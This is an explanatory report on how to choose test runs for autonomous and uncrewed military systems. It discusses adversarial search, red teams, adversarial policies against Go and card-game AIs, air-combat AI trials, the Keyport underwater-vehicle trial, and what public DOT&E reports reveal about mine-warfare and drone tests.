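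Red teams also learn as they play. Suppose a team loses its first six games against the truck, discovers a tactic that works and wins the next six. The truck's overall success rate is 50%, but that averages its results against an inexperienced enemy and an experienced one, and doesn't show how it performs against either. Analysts should plot such results in order and treat the team as the unit of analysis instead of the game, just as they count drives instead of camera frames. The players' explanations may be more useful than the score. War on the Rocks has also argued for human play on the grounds that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why people reach their decisions.

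A program that searches for a winning opponent can play far more games than people can. It can train a new player by trial and error against a frozen copy of the system, or look for game situations in which the system blunders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which takes the second approach and needs no training. But a search can use only the moves the simulator allows. If the simulated enemy can't dig a ditch across the track, the search won't test how the system responds to one.

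The three sources work best together. When a red team finds a tactic that stops the truck, testers can script it, measure its effect in a designed experiment, and search for worse variants. The red team can then try the worst of them against a real truck.

### A wargame study with 20,000 scenarios

*Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, combined several of the methods described so far to find weaknesses in game-playing programs. Atlatl is a simple computer wargame in which red and blue forces take turns moving infantry, armour and artillery across a board of hexagons with different kinds of terrain. Combat involves no chance, and the score depends on kills, losses and holding urban areas, as *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024) explains.

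The thesis tested three players on a small scenario. Two of them, NAMaiV5 and NAMaiV9, followed scripts. The third, Pascal, was a neural network that had trained on that scenario. The study had three stages:

1. A Latin hypercube generated 20,000 varied scenarios. The score for each was the difference between a Blue-against-Red match and a Red-against-Red match. The second match provides a baseline, since a scenario that gives one side too few units will produce a lopsided result whoever plays it.
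2. Sobol indices identified the most influential parameters.
3. A *neighbourhood search* looked for scenarios that made a player do badly. A search of this type starts from one scenario, tries small changes to it, moves to a change that lowers the score and repeats the process.

The search lowered performance by up to 65%. It found larger reductions than differential evolution, a standard method that creates new candidates by combining existing ones, and did so more efficiently. Changes to the terrain near the centre of the map had especially consistent effects.

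The scripted players did worst when the forces were unequal or the opponent changed, while the neural network was more sensitive to scenario length and to clusters of terrain it had not encountered before. Hard scenarios built to test a scripted player could therefore miss the worst conditions for a network that replaces it.

This finding comes from three players and one small scenario, so it can't establish how scripted and neural players differ in general. Pascal's trouble with new terrain is unsurprising because the network was trained on a single scenario. The 65% figure is the largest reduction, not a typical one.

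The search could also change the terrain, while a real enemy can change only things like its tactics and the number of tanks it brings. Much of the study is therefore closer to the earlier searches over obstacles and currents than to a search over enemy strategies. To estimate what an enemy could do, testers would search only over what the enemy controls and hold everything else fixed.

### Strong players that lose to trained opponents

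The clearest evidence that a high average can hide a very low minimum comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The opponents won more than 97% of their games against it by drawing it into serious blunders, although *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that amateurs beat these opponents easily.

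This result undermines rating systems such as Elo, which give each player one number based on past games. KataGo beats the amateur, the trained opponent beats KataGo, and the amateur beats the trained opponent. No three ratings can place every winner above the player it beat, so a tester who ranks systems by rating alone cannot represent the weakness.

The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: extra training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Testers who check an updated system only against the old attackers may therefore pass one that a new attacker would beat.

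*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in a two-player fighting game, where newly trained opponents beat fixed agents 91% to 96% of the time, depending on which side the agents played. Training agents against a varied league of opponents made them harder to exploit, but human players could still beat the agents they faced fairly consistently with some simple strategies.

In the most recent of these experiments, Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared players of a card game. ByteRL, the reigning champion program, chooses each move without looking ahead. Rubin built a rival that examines possible plans for its turn against many guesses about the opponent's hidden cards. In one set of head-to-head games, the rival won 50.5%, which makes the two look equal. Rubin then trained an attacker against each:

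| Player under attack | Attacker's win rate after training |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no look-ahead | 90% |
| Rival with 16 guesses per decision | 62% |
| Rival with 64 guesses per decision | 69% |

Two players that were evenly matched head to head were 28 points apart against opponents trained to beat them. The comparison is rough because Rubin used different settings for the head-to-head games and the attacks, and ran only one attack on each player. All three players still lost most of their games to the attacker.

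Anderson and colleagues help explain why learned players have such gaps. A program that learns by playing visits only a small part of a large game. Without an opponent, its estimate of its own score could still be accurate, because its own choices would keep it among positions it had visited. An opponent can steer the game to positions the program never visited, where its estimate has no basis.

They demonstrated this in Atlatl, with a scenario of about a billion possible positions. After ordinary training, the red player scored below its own estimate against some of 16 scripted opponents. The blue player did not, but its training had not guaranteed that result. The team then included the 16 opponents in the training. After about 500,000 practice games, which took about 20 minutes of computing, both players did at least as well as they had estimated against all 16. The guarantee covers only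 those 16 opponents. The method also had a drawback with longer training, because the guaranteed scores of players trained this way tended to be more cautious.

### What the air-combat trials measured

The best-known military tests of learned players against opponents come from air combat. In 2019 and 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a competition in which eight teams built programs for simulated dogfights. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that created RAPT supplied the simulator and a series of increasingly advanced opponents, described in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The simplest opponent flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Others followed scripts that chose a response based on the state of the fight. The most advanced had learned by playing against earlier versions of itself.

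A ladder like this shows how much skill it takes to beat a program. But the teams received the laboratory's opponents in advance and could train against them. Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who watched the early trials, said the better programs coped well with predictable opponents but struggled with any that did something "even just a little different", according to The Daily Beast's *Inside the Wild Finale of DARPA's Simulated Drone Dogfights*.

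In the final event, Heron Systems' program beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Even if the fights were independent, five wins out of five are compatible with a true win rate as low as 48%, and all five were against the same pilot. The pilot lasted longer in the fifth fight after changing manoeuvres, which suggests that the pilot was starting to adapt when the match ended. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the programs had unrealistic advantages, including perfect information about the state of the fight.

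Developers often measure progress by testing a program against an earlier version. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program flying a simulated F-16 won 64% of its fights against its predecessor and lost 15%, with the rest drawn. This shows that the program improved, but the predecessor was not trained to find the new version's weaknesses. An attacker trained to do so, as in the Go and card-game experiments, would be a harder test.

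DARPA and the Air Force later moved learned programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard. Officials said after the dogfight trials that the programs "performed well in general", but Breaking Defense reported that the officials withheld the win/loss ratio on national security grounds. Outsiders can't judge from this how well the programs did against a skilled pilot, or how they would do against one who had time to study them.

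*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported in August 2026 that programs using an infrared sensor had flown 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). These flights provide the real sensor data that the simulated dogfights lacked. They show how the programs perform against an adapting opponent only to the extent that the T-38's pilot was free to try to escape.

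DARPA (2026) announced that a second group of F-16s, converted from the operational fleet, began flying under AI control that summer. The next step is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At that distance each side has more to hide, so testers will need to vary what the opponent knows as well as how it flies.

### Could a real enemy do it?

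A search may find an opponent that no enemy could imitate. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from military image-recognition systems and found many of them infeasible, because an attacker would need too much knowledge of the system or would have no practical way to deliver the attack. Computer opponents can also fail to behave as a real enemy would. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe) evaluated an AI that played the adversary in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, and found that the AI failed to capture the volatile, personality-driven decisions that mark Russian behaviour in a crisis.

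Testers can answer part of this objection by limiting the search to the equipment, information and time that an enemy might have. They can also check how precise the winning strategy has to be. Suppose a search finds that forty decoys, each placed to the nearest centimetre, defeat the truck. The weakness is serious if the truck still fails when a soldier puts out three decoys by eye, but it matters much less if the truck succeeds once the decoys move by half a metre.

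Plausibility scores are a more doubtful remedy. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) tests military plans in 50 scenarios. Red-team programs attack each plan, and a separate score measures how well plans follow doctrine. Such a score could filter out absurd enemy plans, but it would also filter out plans that succeed by ignoring doctrine.

In the Go experiments, human experts learned the winning approach from the trained opponents and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. People may need a machine to find a weakness that they can then exploit on their own.

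A stronger objection is that the attackers in these experiments practised against a frozen copy of their target for as long as they needed, while an enemy may see a weapon only a few times. But autonomous vehicles are often meant to be expendable, and an enemy who captures one may be able to copy its software. Testers can address this uncertainty by reporting how quickly the attacker improves. In the card game, the attacker reached a 90% win rate against ByteRL within the first 50 of 250 rounds of training. A system that is beaten that quickly is at more risk than one that holds out for all 250.

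### When a search finds no winning opponent

The lowest score a search finds may be higher than the true minimum, because the search never tries every strategy. If a search finds no way to beat the system, the system may be sound, the search may have been weak, or the simulator may have left out the winning move. DoD makes this point about safety in general: "Proving that something exists is far easier than proving that something does not exist."

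Testing against many opponents doesn't remove the problem. If testers draw 200 opponents at random from a population and the system beats them all, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of that population would beat it. But an enemy doesn't choose its tactics at random, and it needs to find only one way to win.

A search that finds no weaknesses is informative if testers know how good the search is. They can find out by planting weaknesses in copies of the system, as software testers plant bugs, and counting how many the search finds. Finding nothing in the original is mildly reassuring if the search found nine out of ten planted weaknesses, but means very little if it found two. Even a high score shows only that the search is good at finding the kinds of weakness that somebody thought to plant.

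Testers can use a search to compare two versions of a system even if it doesn't find the worst case for either. If the same attacker, with the same amount of training, beats one version of the truck 90% of the time and another 60%, the second is probably safer, although its true minimum remains unknown. For very small problems, testers can calculate the security level exactly. One Atlatl scenario has only about 13,000 positions, few enough for a program to examine them all. A single decision routine in a vehicle might be small enough for this method, but a whole mission is too large.

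Real enemies will continue searching for weaknesses after the tests end, and they learn more about the system with each engagement. DoD therefore advises that red teams keep trying to defeat a system after it enters service.

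## What these methods found in unmanned programs

Most of the evidence so far on how to choose runs for autonomous systems comes from simulators, games and software with planted bugs. Much less has been published on real uncrewed vehicles. A test design deserves credit only for findings that a competent tester would probably have missed without it. If a mine-hunting vehicle breaks down on its second trip, for example, almost any plan that put it in the water would have exposed the fault.

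### From the simulator to the water at Keyport

The best-documented case is a trial at the Navy's Keyport range in Washington State from 14 to 17 November 2017. RAPT, the boundary-search program, generated the missions, and a real underwater vehicle ran them. Mullins calls this the first study to generate field tests by search, because earlier researchers had worked only in simulation.

The vehicle was an Iver2, about 1.5 metres long and 27 kilograms in weight. Its decision software, which stood in for a Navy system, came from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built RAPT. To make the simulator realistic, the team measured the vehicle's drag, buoyancy, speed and battery drain in Chesapeake Bay. They also added navigation drift, and tidal currents based on data from stations near Keyport.

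The team then had to adapt the simulated mission so they could run it on a range. They moved everything closer together so that each run took less than 30 minutes. They could not put large obstacles in the water, and the Iver2 had no sonar to detect them, so they replaced the obstacles with no-go areas on a map only. A simulated sonar reported these areas to the software as the vehicle approached. The team also dropped three small obstacles, whose six coordinates rarely changed the outcome, and added the battery's starting charge, which left 13 factors.

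RAPT generated 150,000 missions, 30,000 of them by a search of the whole factor space and the rest adaptively. About 123,000 were valid and ran to completion. The compressed mission was easy for the vehicle, which completed its tasks in 93% of cases. When it started with more than 16% of its charge, it nearly always succeeded unless the window for transmitting its data closed too early. But it broke a safety rule in 57% of the missions, usually near a waypoint or on the path between two.

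Most of the boundary pairs were therefore uninteresting. In these pairs, the vehicle took almost the same route in both missions but clipped the edge of a no-go area in one. The team looked instead at narrower scores, such as which survey areas the vehicle completed, and picked five pairs in which it made different decisions. They left out some boundaries caused by intermittent software faults, because testing those properly would have taken more time on the water than they had. This made the chosen behaviour easier to reproduce but meant the trial would reveal less about faults.

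Before going to sea, the team simulated 2,000 slightly altered copies of each of the ten missions. Most of the missions were much closer to a boundary than the main search had suggested, and some were close to a boundary that nobody had noticed. In one pair, a very small change in the length of the transmission window could raise the number of completed survey areas from one to three. The team prepared versions of the two most sensitive pairs with the missions further apart, in case the originals failed.

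The range allowed 24 runs. Running each of the ten missions twice would use 20 of them and leave four spare.

### What the real vehicle did at each boundary

The first runs exposed two errors in the simulator. The tide data had almost no relation to the currents at Keyport, and the vehicle's speed was wrong. (Mullins describes the real vehicle as faster than the simulated one in one passage and slower in others, so the direction of the error is unclear.) Together the errors made the vehicle behave as if its time windows were later and its battery fuller, which shifted each performance boundary.

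| Boundary | Difference between the two simulated missions | Result at Keyport |
|---|---|---|
| No-go collision | Whether the vehicle enters a no-go area while trying to reach the first waypoint | Reproduced as simulated |
| Waypoint abort | Whether it gives up on the second waypoint or tries to reach it and hits a no-go area | Decision reproduced, but the rest of the route differed |
| Mission abort | Whether it finishes its survey or leaves early to transmit | Both original missions fell on the same side; reproduced after the team changed the transmission windows |
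| Mission return | Whether it resumes the survey after transmitting or goes home | Both original missions fell on the same side; reproduced after the team reduced the starting charge, but the vehicle turned back earlier than predicted |
| Transmission first | Whether transmitting before the survey saves enough fuel to finish | Reproduced as simulated, in one run of each mission |

Unsafe weather prevented repeat runs at the last boundary. For the other four, Mullins overlays the tracks of repeated runs but doesn't give the number of runs at each. A single run on each side of a boundary can confirm that the two missions end differently, but it can't show how often either mission would have the other outcome.

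Mullins concludes that the vehicle showed all the targeted behaviours, and that the team had predicted them either in the original search or in the study of altered copies. This is true but generous, because thousands of copies around each pair produced several possible behaviours, which made it easier for a run at sea to match one of them. The team also moved two pairs of missions until their outcomes differed. This confirmed that both behaviours exist, but the simulator had put the boundary between them in the wrong place.

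A competent tester could have found some of these behaviours without a search. Any vehicle that manages its battery charge will return early if it starts with too little, so one run with a full battery and one with a nearly empty one should reveal something like the mission-return boundary. Safety failures were also common enough that five randomly chosen missions would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one, if they failed as often as the missions in the simulated data.

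The waypoint-abort pair is better evidence that the search is useful. When a no-go area was very close to the second waypoint, the vehicle gave up on the waypoint. When the area was somewhat further away, the vehicle tried to reach the waypoint and hit the area. The dangerous position was probably between the closest position and a distant one, and a tester might try only those two because a closer hazard would naturally seem more dangerous.

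Any launch would have exposed the bad tide data, but the preparation helped the team deal with it because the altered missions were ready and the four spare runs left some room to adjust. Mullins recommends developing an automatic way to estimate such shifts during a trial and correct the remaining predictions.

### Righting a bomb-disposal robot

Mullins used a similar search on a problem with physical boundaries. A ground robot that tips over may have to push itself upright with its arm. The arm's position determines which sides the robot can rest on. A small arm movement can shift the robot's centre of mass past the edge of the side it is resting on, toppling it onto another side. The program searches for these tipping points and maps which resting positions lead to which. An engineer can then look for a route from any position to upright.

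The study first compared the search with an even grid on three simple robot models, which had one, two and three joints. Earlier researchers had validated the maps for these robots on hardware. Both methods produced the same maps, but the search needed about a tenth as many simulated positions. For the two-joint robot, simulation time fell from 550 to 75 seconds.

Mullins then analysed a robot from the Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System, a Navy-sponsored family of bomb-disposal machines. Its arm has five joints:

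- With only the joint that raises and lowers the shoulder, the robot could right itself from 78% of positions.
- With the joint that turns the shoulder as well, it could do so from all of them.
- With the elbow added, it could reach the upright position from almost anywhere with hardly any fall, which reduces the shock to the robot.
- The wrist and gripper made almost no difference.

Mullins estimated how long the grid would take on this robot rather than running it. The robot can rest on about 200 faces in each arm position, and a grid with 5-degree steps has 36 settings per joint. With four joints, the grid would require 200 × 36⁴, or about 336 million, simulated positions and more than a month of computing.

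An engineer with a real robot could probably have discovered in an afternoon that one shoulder joint was not enough. The method was more useful for showing that a robot with two joints can recover from any position, because that requires a search of the whole space. But the result applies to a simulated robot on flat ground, and the simulation ignored limits on motor strength and momentum during arm movements. The bomb-disposal study included no trials with the real machine.

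### A mine neutralizer with a published design

The most complete public test design for an uncrewed naval system is for a small, helicopter-launched underwater vehicle that destroys mines. An operator guides it to the mine through a fibre-optic cable and detonates its warhead, so it is remotely controlled rather than autonomous. *Mine Neutralization Case Study* (McGinnity, 2014) describes how analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses planned the vehicle's operational tests.

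The main response was the time taken to neutralize a mine. The requirement was 15 minutes, and each run stopped after 45, the longest the vehicle could operate. A run that reaches the limit is *censored*, which means that analysts know only that the true time is longer than 45 minutes. Leaving out these runs would make the system look faster than it is. Instead, the analysis multiplies together two kinds of term:

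- for a completed run, the probability density of the observed time
- for a censored run, the probability that the time exceeds 45 minutes.

Analysts then choose the model that maximizes this product. McGinnity notes that the method assumes the vehicle would eventually find every mine. If it can't detect some type of stealthy mine however long it searches, the model will be wrong for that type.

The factors included the type of mine, its depth, the length of its tether, the error in its reported position, the current and the sea state. Testers could not control the sea, so they planned to hold events in different places:

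| Location | Runs | Likely conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Panama City, Florida | 84 | Clear water, weak current, smooth bottom, calm sea |
| Norfolk, Virginia | 31 | Murkier water, stronger current, varied bottom |
| Riviera Beach, Florida | 24 | Medium current |
| San Diego, California | 4 | Rougher sea |

By August 2014 the testers had completed the Norfolk event and two of the four events at Panama City. To find out what effects they could detect with those runs, the analysts simulated the whole test many times. They generated times in which one factor raised the median from 15 minutes to 25, cut off any time above 45 minutes, and fitted one model with the factor and one without it. The power is the share of simulated tests in which the two models differed significantly.

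| Factor | Power with completed runs | Power with planned runs added |
|---|---|---|
| Type of mine | 62% | 80% |
| Error in the mine's reported position | 75% | 87% |
| Current | 29% | 60% |
| Sea state | 44% | 50% |

These figures allow a 20% risk of a false alarm, so the completed runs would "detect" an effect of current 20% of the time if there were none. They would detect one only 29% of the time if strong current added ten minutes, partly because the locations with strong currents also tended to have murky water and a rougher bottom. The planned runs in medium current would help considerably, but four runs at San Diego would help much less with sea state.

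The power calculation revealed a gap in the 115 runs in Norfolk and Panama City that a competent tester might have missed, and it did so while there was still time to fill it. McGinnity gives the plan but no measured times, so the case study provides no evidence on whether current slows the system down.

### Mine hunters and minesweepers

DOT&E's annual reports summarise what went wrong in tests of uncrewed naval vehicles but generally give few details of the test design.

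Knifefish is an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed for mines. After each mission, machine-learning software on the host ship examines the sonar data. In May 2019, Navy operators ran 12 missions near the entrance to Boston harbour, six in each of two areas. The targets included moored and bottom mines. In two of the missions, the operators also launched a second vehicle nearby to check for interference.

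According to DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV*, the system needed further development. It failed to meet the Navy's reliability threshold, and hardware failures ended two sorties. Unlike those findings, the test limitations that DOT&E identified resulted from the choice of runs. The two test areas resembled the places where developers had trained and tuned the classifier, and the targets were a limited set of mine types that the developers had also used. The test therefore could not show how well Knifefish would work in a new environment or against unfamiliar mines. It also provided no data on whether the software could tell mines from similar-looking objects, and could not fully assess how burial depth affects detection.

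Comparing the training and test conditions beforehand could have exposed the overlap. A design with a new site and new mine types would have been more informative even with the same 12 missions, while more missions in the same two areas would not have solved the problem. Before the Boston test, an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) had found that the programme had not demonstrated its main requirement, to detect, classify and identify bottom and buried mines in a single pass.

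The Unmanned Influence Sweep System is a robotic boat that tows equipment imitating a ship's magnetic field and noise, so that mines detonate harmlessly. Its November 2019 test off Florida went wrong even though the approved plan contained suitable runs. According to DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*, the Navy's test command issued an incorrect directive, and the mission planner programmed sweeps against mines with different characteristics from those in the plan. The testers completed every planned mission but could not compare the results with the Navy's requirements.

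The boat swept mines but did not always clear as many as planned. DOT&E traced this to inaccurate planning factors from developmental testing, such as how wide a strip the boat sweeps and how likely it is to set off a given mine. As a hypothetical example, suppose a planner believes that each pass will trigger 80% of the mines in its path. If the passes are independent, two should clear 1 − 0.2², or 96%. If the true figure is 60%, they will clear only 84%. A designed experiment in developmental testing is a good way to measure such probabilities for different mines and seabeds, so better design could have helped before the operational test began.

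The noise generator also failed during the test, and nobody noticed until afterwards. Recording its output on every run would have revealed the failure, whatever the experimental design. Range safety rules prohibited night operations, so the test could not compare day with night, an obvious factor. The boat's cameras and radar were too poor for a remote operator to avoid other vessels reliably without help from safety boats.

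The following year's edition of DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* describes further tests off Florida and California in 2021. The boat again activated the simulated mines, but the mission-planning problem remained. Because of maintenance trouble and a shortage of targets, the Navy ran only about half of the planned shallow-water missions off California. DOT&E had not yet determined whether the data were sufficient to evaluate the system.

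The older Remote Minehunting System, whose early results mixed the effects of location and sonar mounting, had a similar history. In August 2006 testers found that the vehicle had become more reliable, but DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)* concluded that the test could not show how well its sonar located and classified mine-like objects.

### Collision avoidance at sea

Before the launch of Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship designed to track submarines, engineers tested its navigation software on surrogate boats. Naval Technology reported that in 101 scenarios the software successfully changed the boat's course and speed and kept it 1 kilometre from an interfering vessel. But testers normally choose the encounters, so these results do not show how often the software would fail in ordinary traffic. Harder trials, with several vessels and adversarial behaviour, were still to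 come.

Such trials also need a consistent way to score a manoeuvre. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory behind RAPT, experts used to stand on the bridge and grade each one by hand, and some captains preferred a turn of 25 degrees while others wanted 30. If different captains grade different runs, the grader becomes a factor missing from the test design. The laboratory has since introduced a scoring tool to several Navy programmes, including Sea Hunter and its sister ship Sea Hawk. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* (Heistand and Payne, 2025) describes a scoring method, modelled on a teacher's marking scheme, for testing whether a new version of the software performs better on the water than the last one. The scores are comparable only if both versions face similar encounters.

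### Uncrewed aircraft

The MQ-4C Triton, a large Navy surveillance drone, has one of the longest public test histories of any uncrewed aircraft. It consists mostly of tests that the Navy could not finish or had not begun:

- In 2016, an assessment found that the aircraft could not independently keep the required distance from other aircraft. It also found problems with sensor control and the temperature of the radar. DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton Unmanned Aircraft System* refers readers to a classified report for details.
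- In 2019, poor reliability, immature systems and weather prevented the Navy from completing the approved test plan, DOT&E reported.
- In 2023, the Navy fielded two aircraft and declared them operational, although immature systems had kept the programme from starting its full operational test. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton* mentions another classified report.
- In 2024, the Navy fielded several new configurations without operational testing, according to DOT&E.
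- In 2025, it did so again, and the full test had still not begun. The 2025 edition of DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton* adds that problems with signals intelligence continued to stand in the way of realistic testing.

Choosing better runs could not have fixed any of these problems. Designed experiments help a team learn more from a test only if the aircraft is ready to fly it, and they lose value when the configuration keeps changing.

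Academic work on uncrewed aircraft has relied more on simulation. In their 2020 thesis at the Air Force's graduate school, *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the officers Cheney and King studied cooperating aircraft in a simulated wide-area search. They listed the lack of measures designed for autonomy and the unlimited number of possible tests among the obstacles to testing such aircraft.

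The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, are a newer case. Public accounts from 2026 describe demonstrations of technology for these jets on other aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate autonomy at exercise using IR sensing* reports that in one large exercise, an MQ-20 drone used an infrared sensor to track airborne targets and estimate their range without switching on a radar. The Navy is developing similar aircraft for its carriers. Seapower's *Navy Demonstrates AI-enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) reports that the Navy used target drones in a second demonstration of coordinated autonomous flight in California in December 2025.

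A successful demonstration shows that the software can perform a task under at least one set of conditions. Analysts would need the settings and outcome of every run, including the failures, to estimate how well it performs across an operational envelope. A run count alone is not enough because it does not show how widely the conditions varied.

In its *Annual Report* for 2025, DOT&E still calls itself an advocate of designed experiments, partly as a way to combine data from separate test events. Combining data this way would suit aircraft that change with every software release, if testers record which version flew in each run.

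### What the public record leaves out

These examples cover eight main systems, apart from the newer combat aircraft:

| System | What is public about the choice of runs | What is public about the results | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iver2 underwater vehicle | Factors, search method and selected missions | Outcome at each of five boundaries | The tool's lead algorithm designer |
| Bomb-disposal robot | Factors and search method | Simulated results | The same designer |
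| Mine neutralizer | Factors, run counts and power | None in the case study | An analyst working on test design |
| Knifefish | Number of missions, areas and broad target types | Summary, with details in a classified report | The test office |
| Robotic minesweeper | Locations and departures from the plan | Summary | The test office |
| Remote Minehunting System | Some planning figures | Partial | The test office |
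| Triton | Little | Summary, with details in classified reports | The test office |
| Sea Hunter's surrogate boats | Number of scenarios and types of encounter | Reported successes | Trade press |

Only the Keyport trial combines a detailed account of how the team chose its runs with results from a real vehicle. Its author, Mullins, also had the strongest interest in a good result of any case here, but did report the bad tide data and the missions that fell on the wrong side of a boundary.

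The gap extends beyond these programmes. DOT&E's 2013 collection of case studies includes no uncrewed vehicle as the main system under test, though the Apache experiment includes a drone as a factor. IDA's *Test Science Research Document Library* lists many papers from 2022 to 2024 on statistical methods and AI testing. One of the closest to a test of an uncrewed vehicle compares live torpedo runs with a Navy simulator, but its summary describes only the statistical method, not how well the two agreed.

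Most published accounts of failures come from the test office, whose reports on Knifefish and the minesweeper are frank about what the tests could not show. But published accounts usually give a conclusion without the data behind it. Public and restricted versions of the same report may also differ. The watchdog group POGO obtained and released a controlled version of one annual report, which, according to Inside Defense, warned that Triton's schedule had little margin for error. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton Unmanned Aircraft* (2025) was released with redactions. POGO's archive preserves the test office's older annual reports, which the Pentagon has removed from its website.

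Secrecy is often justified, since a table of the mines that Knifefish misses would help an enemy choose mines. The Navy could still publish the structure of a test with the sensitive levels replaced by labels such as A, B and C. That would be enough for outsiders to check whether two factors always changed together, or whether the test repeated the conditions used in training.

None of these cases compares two ways of choosing runs on the same fielded system. Every mission at Keyport came from RAPT, so the trial can't show whether 24 runs chosen by an experienced engineer would have revealed as much. The comparison of search and grid for the simple robots comes closest, but it was done in a simulator.

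A fair comparison at sea would take a large budget. If half the runs chosen by a search revealed something the team did not expect, and only a fifth of those chosen by another method did, 12 runs each (the Keyport limit) would give about a 37% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 36 runs each, or 72 in all. A cheaper first step would be to plant known faults in a small vehicle's software, as researchers have done with an aircraft collision-warning module, and give separate teams the same number of runs to find them.
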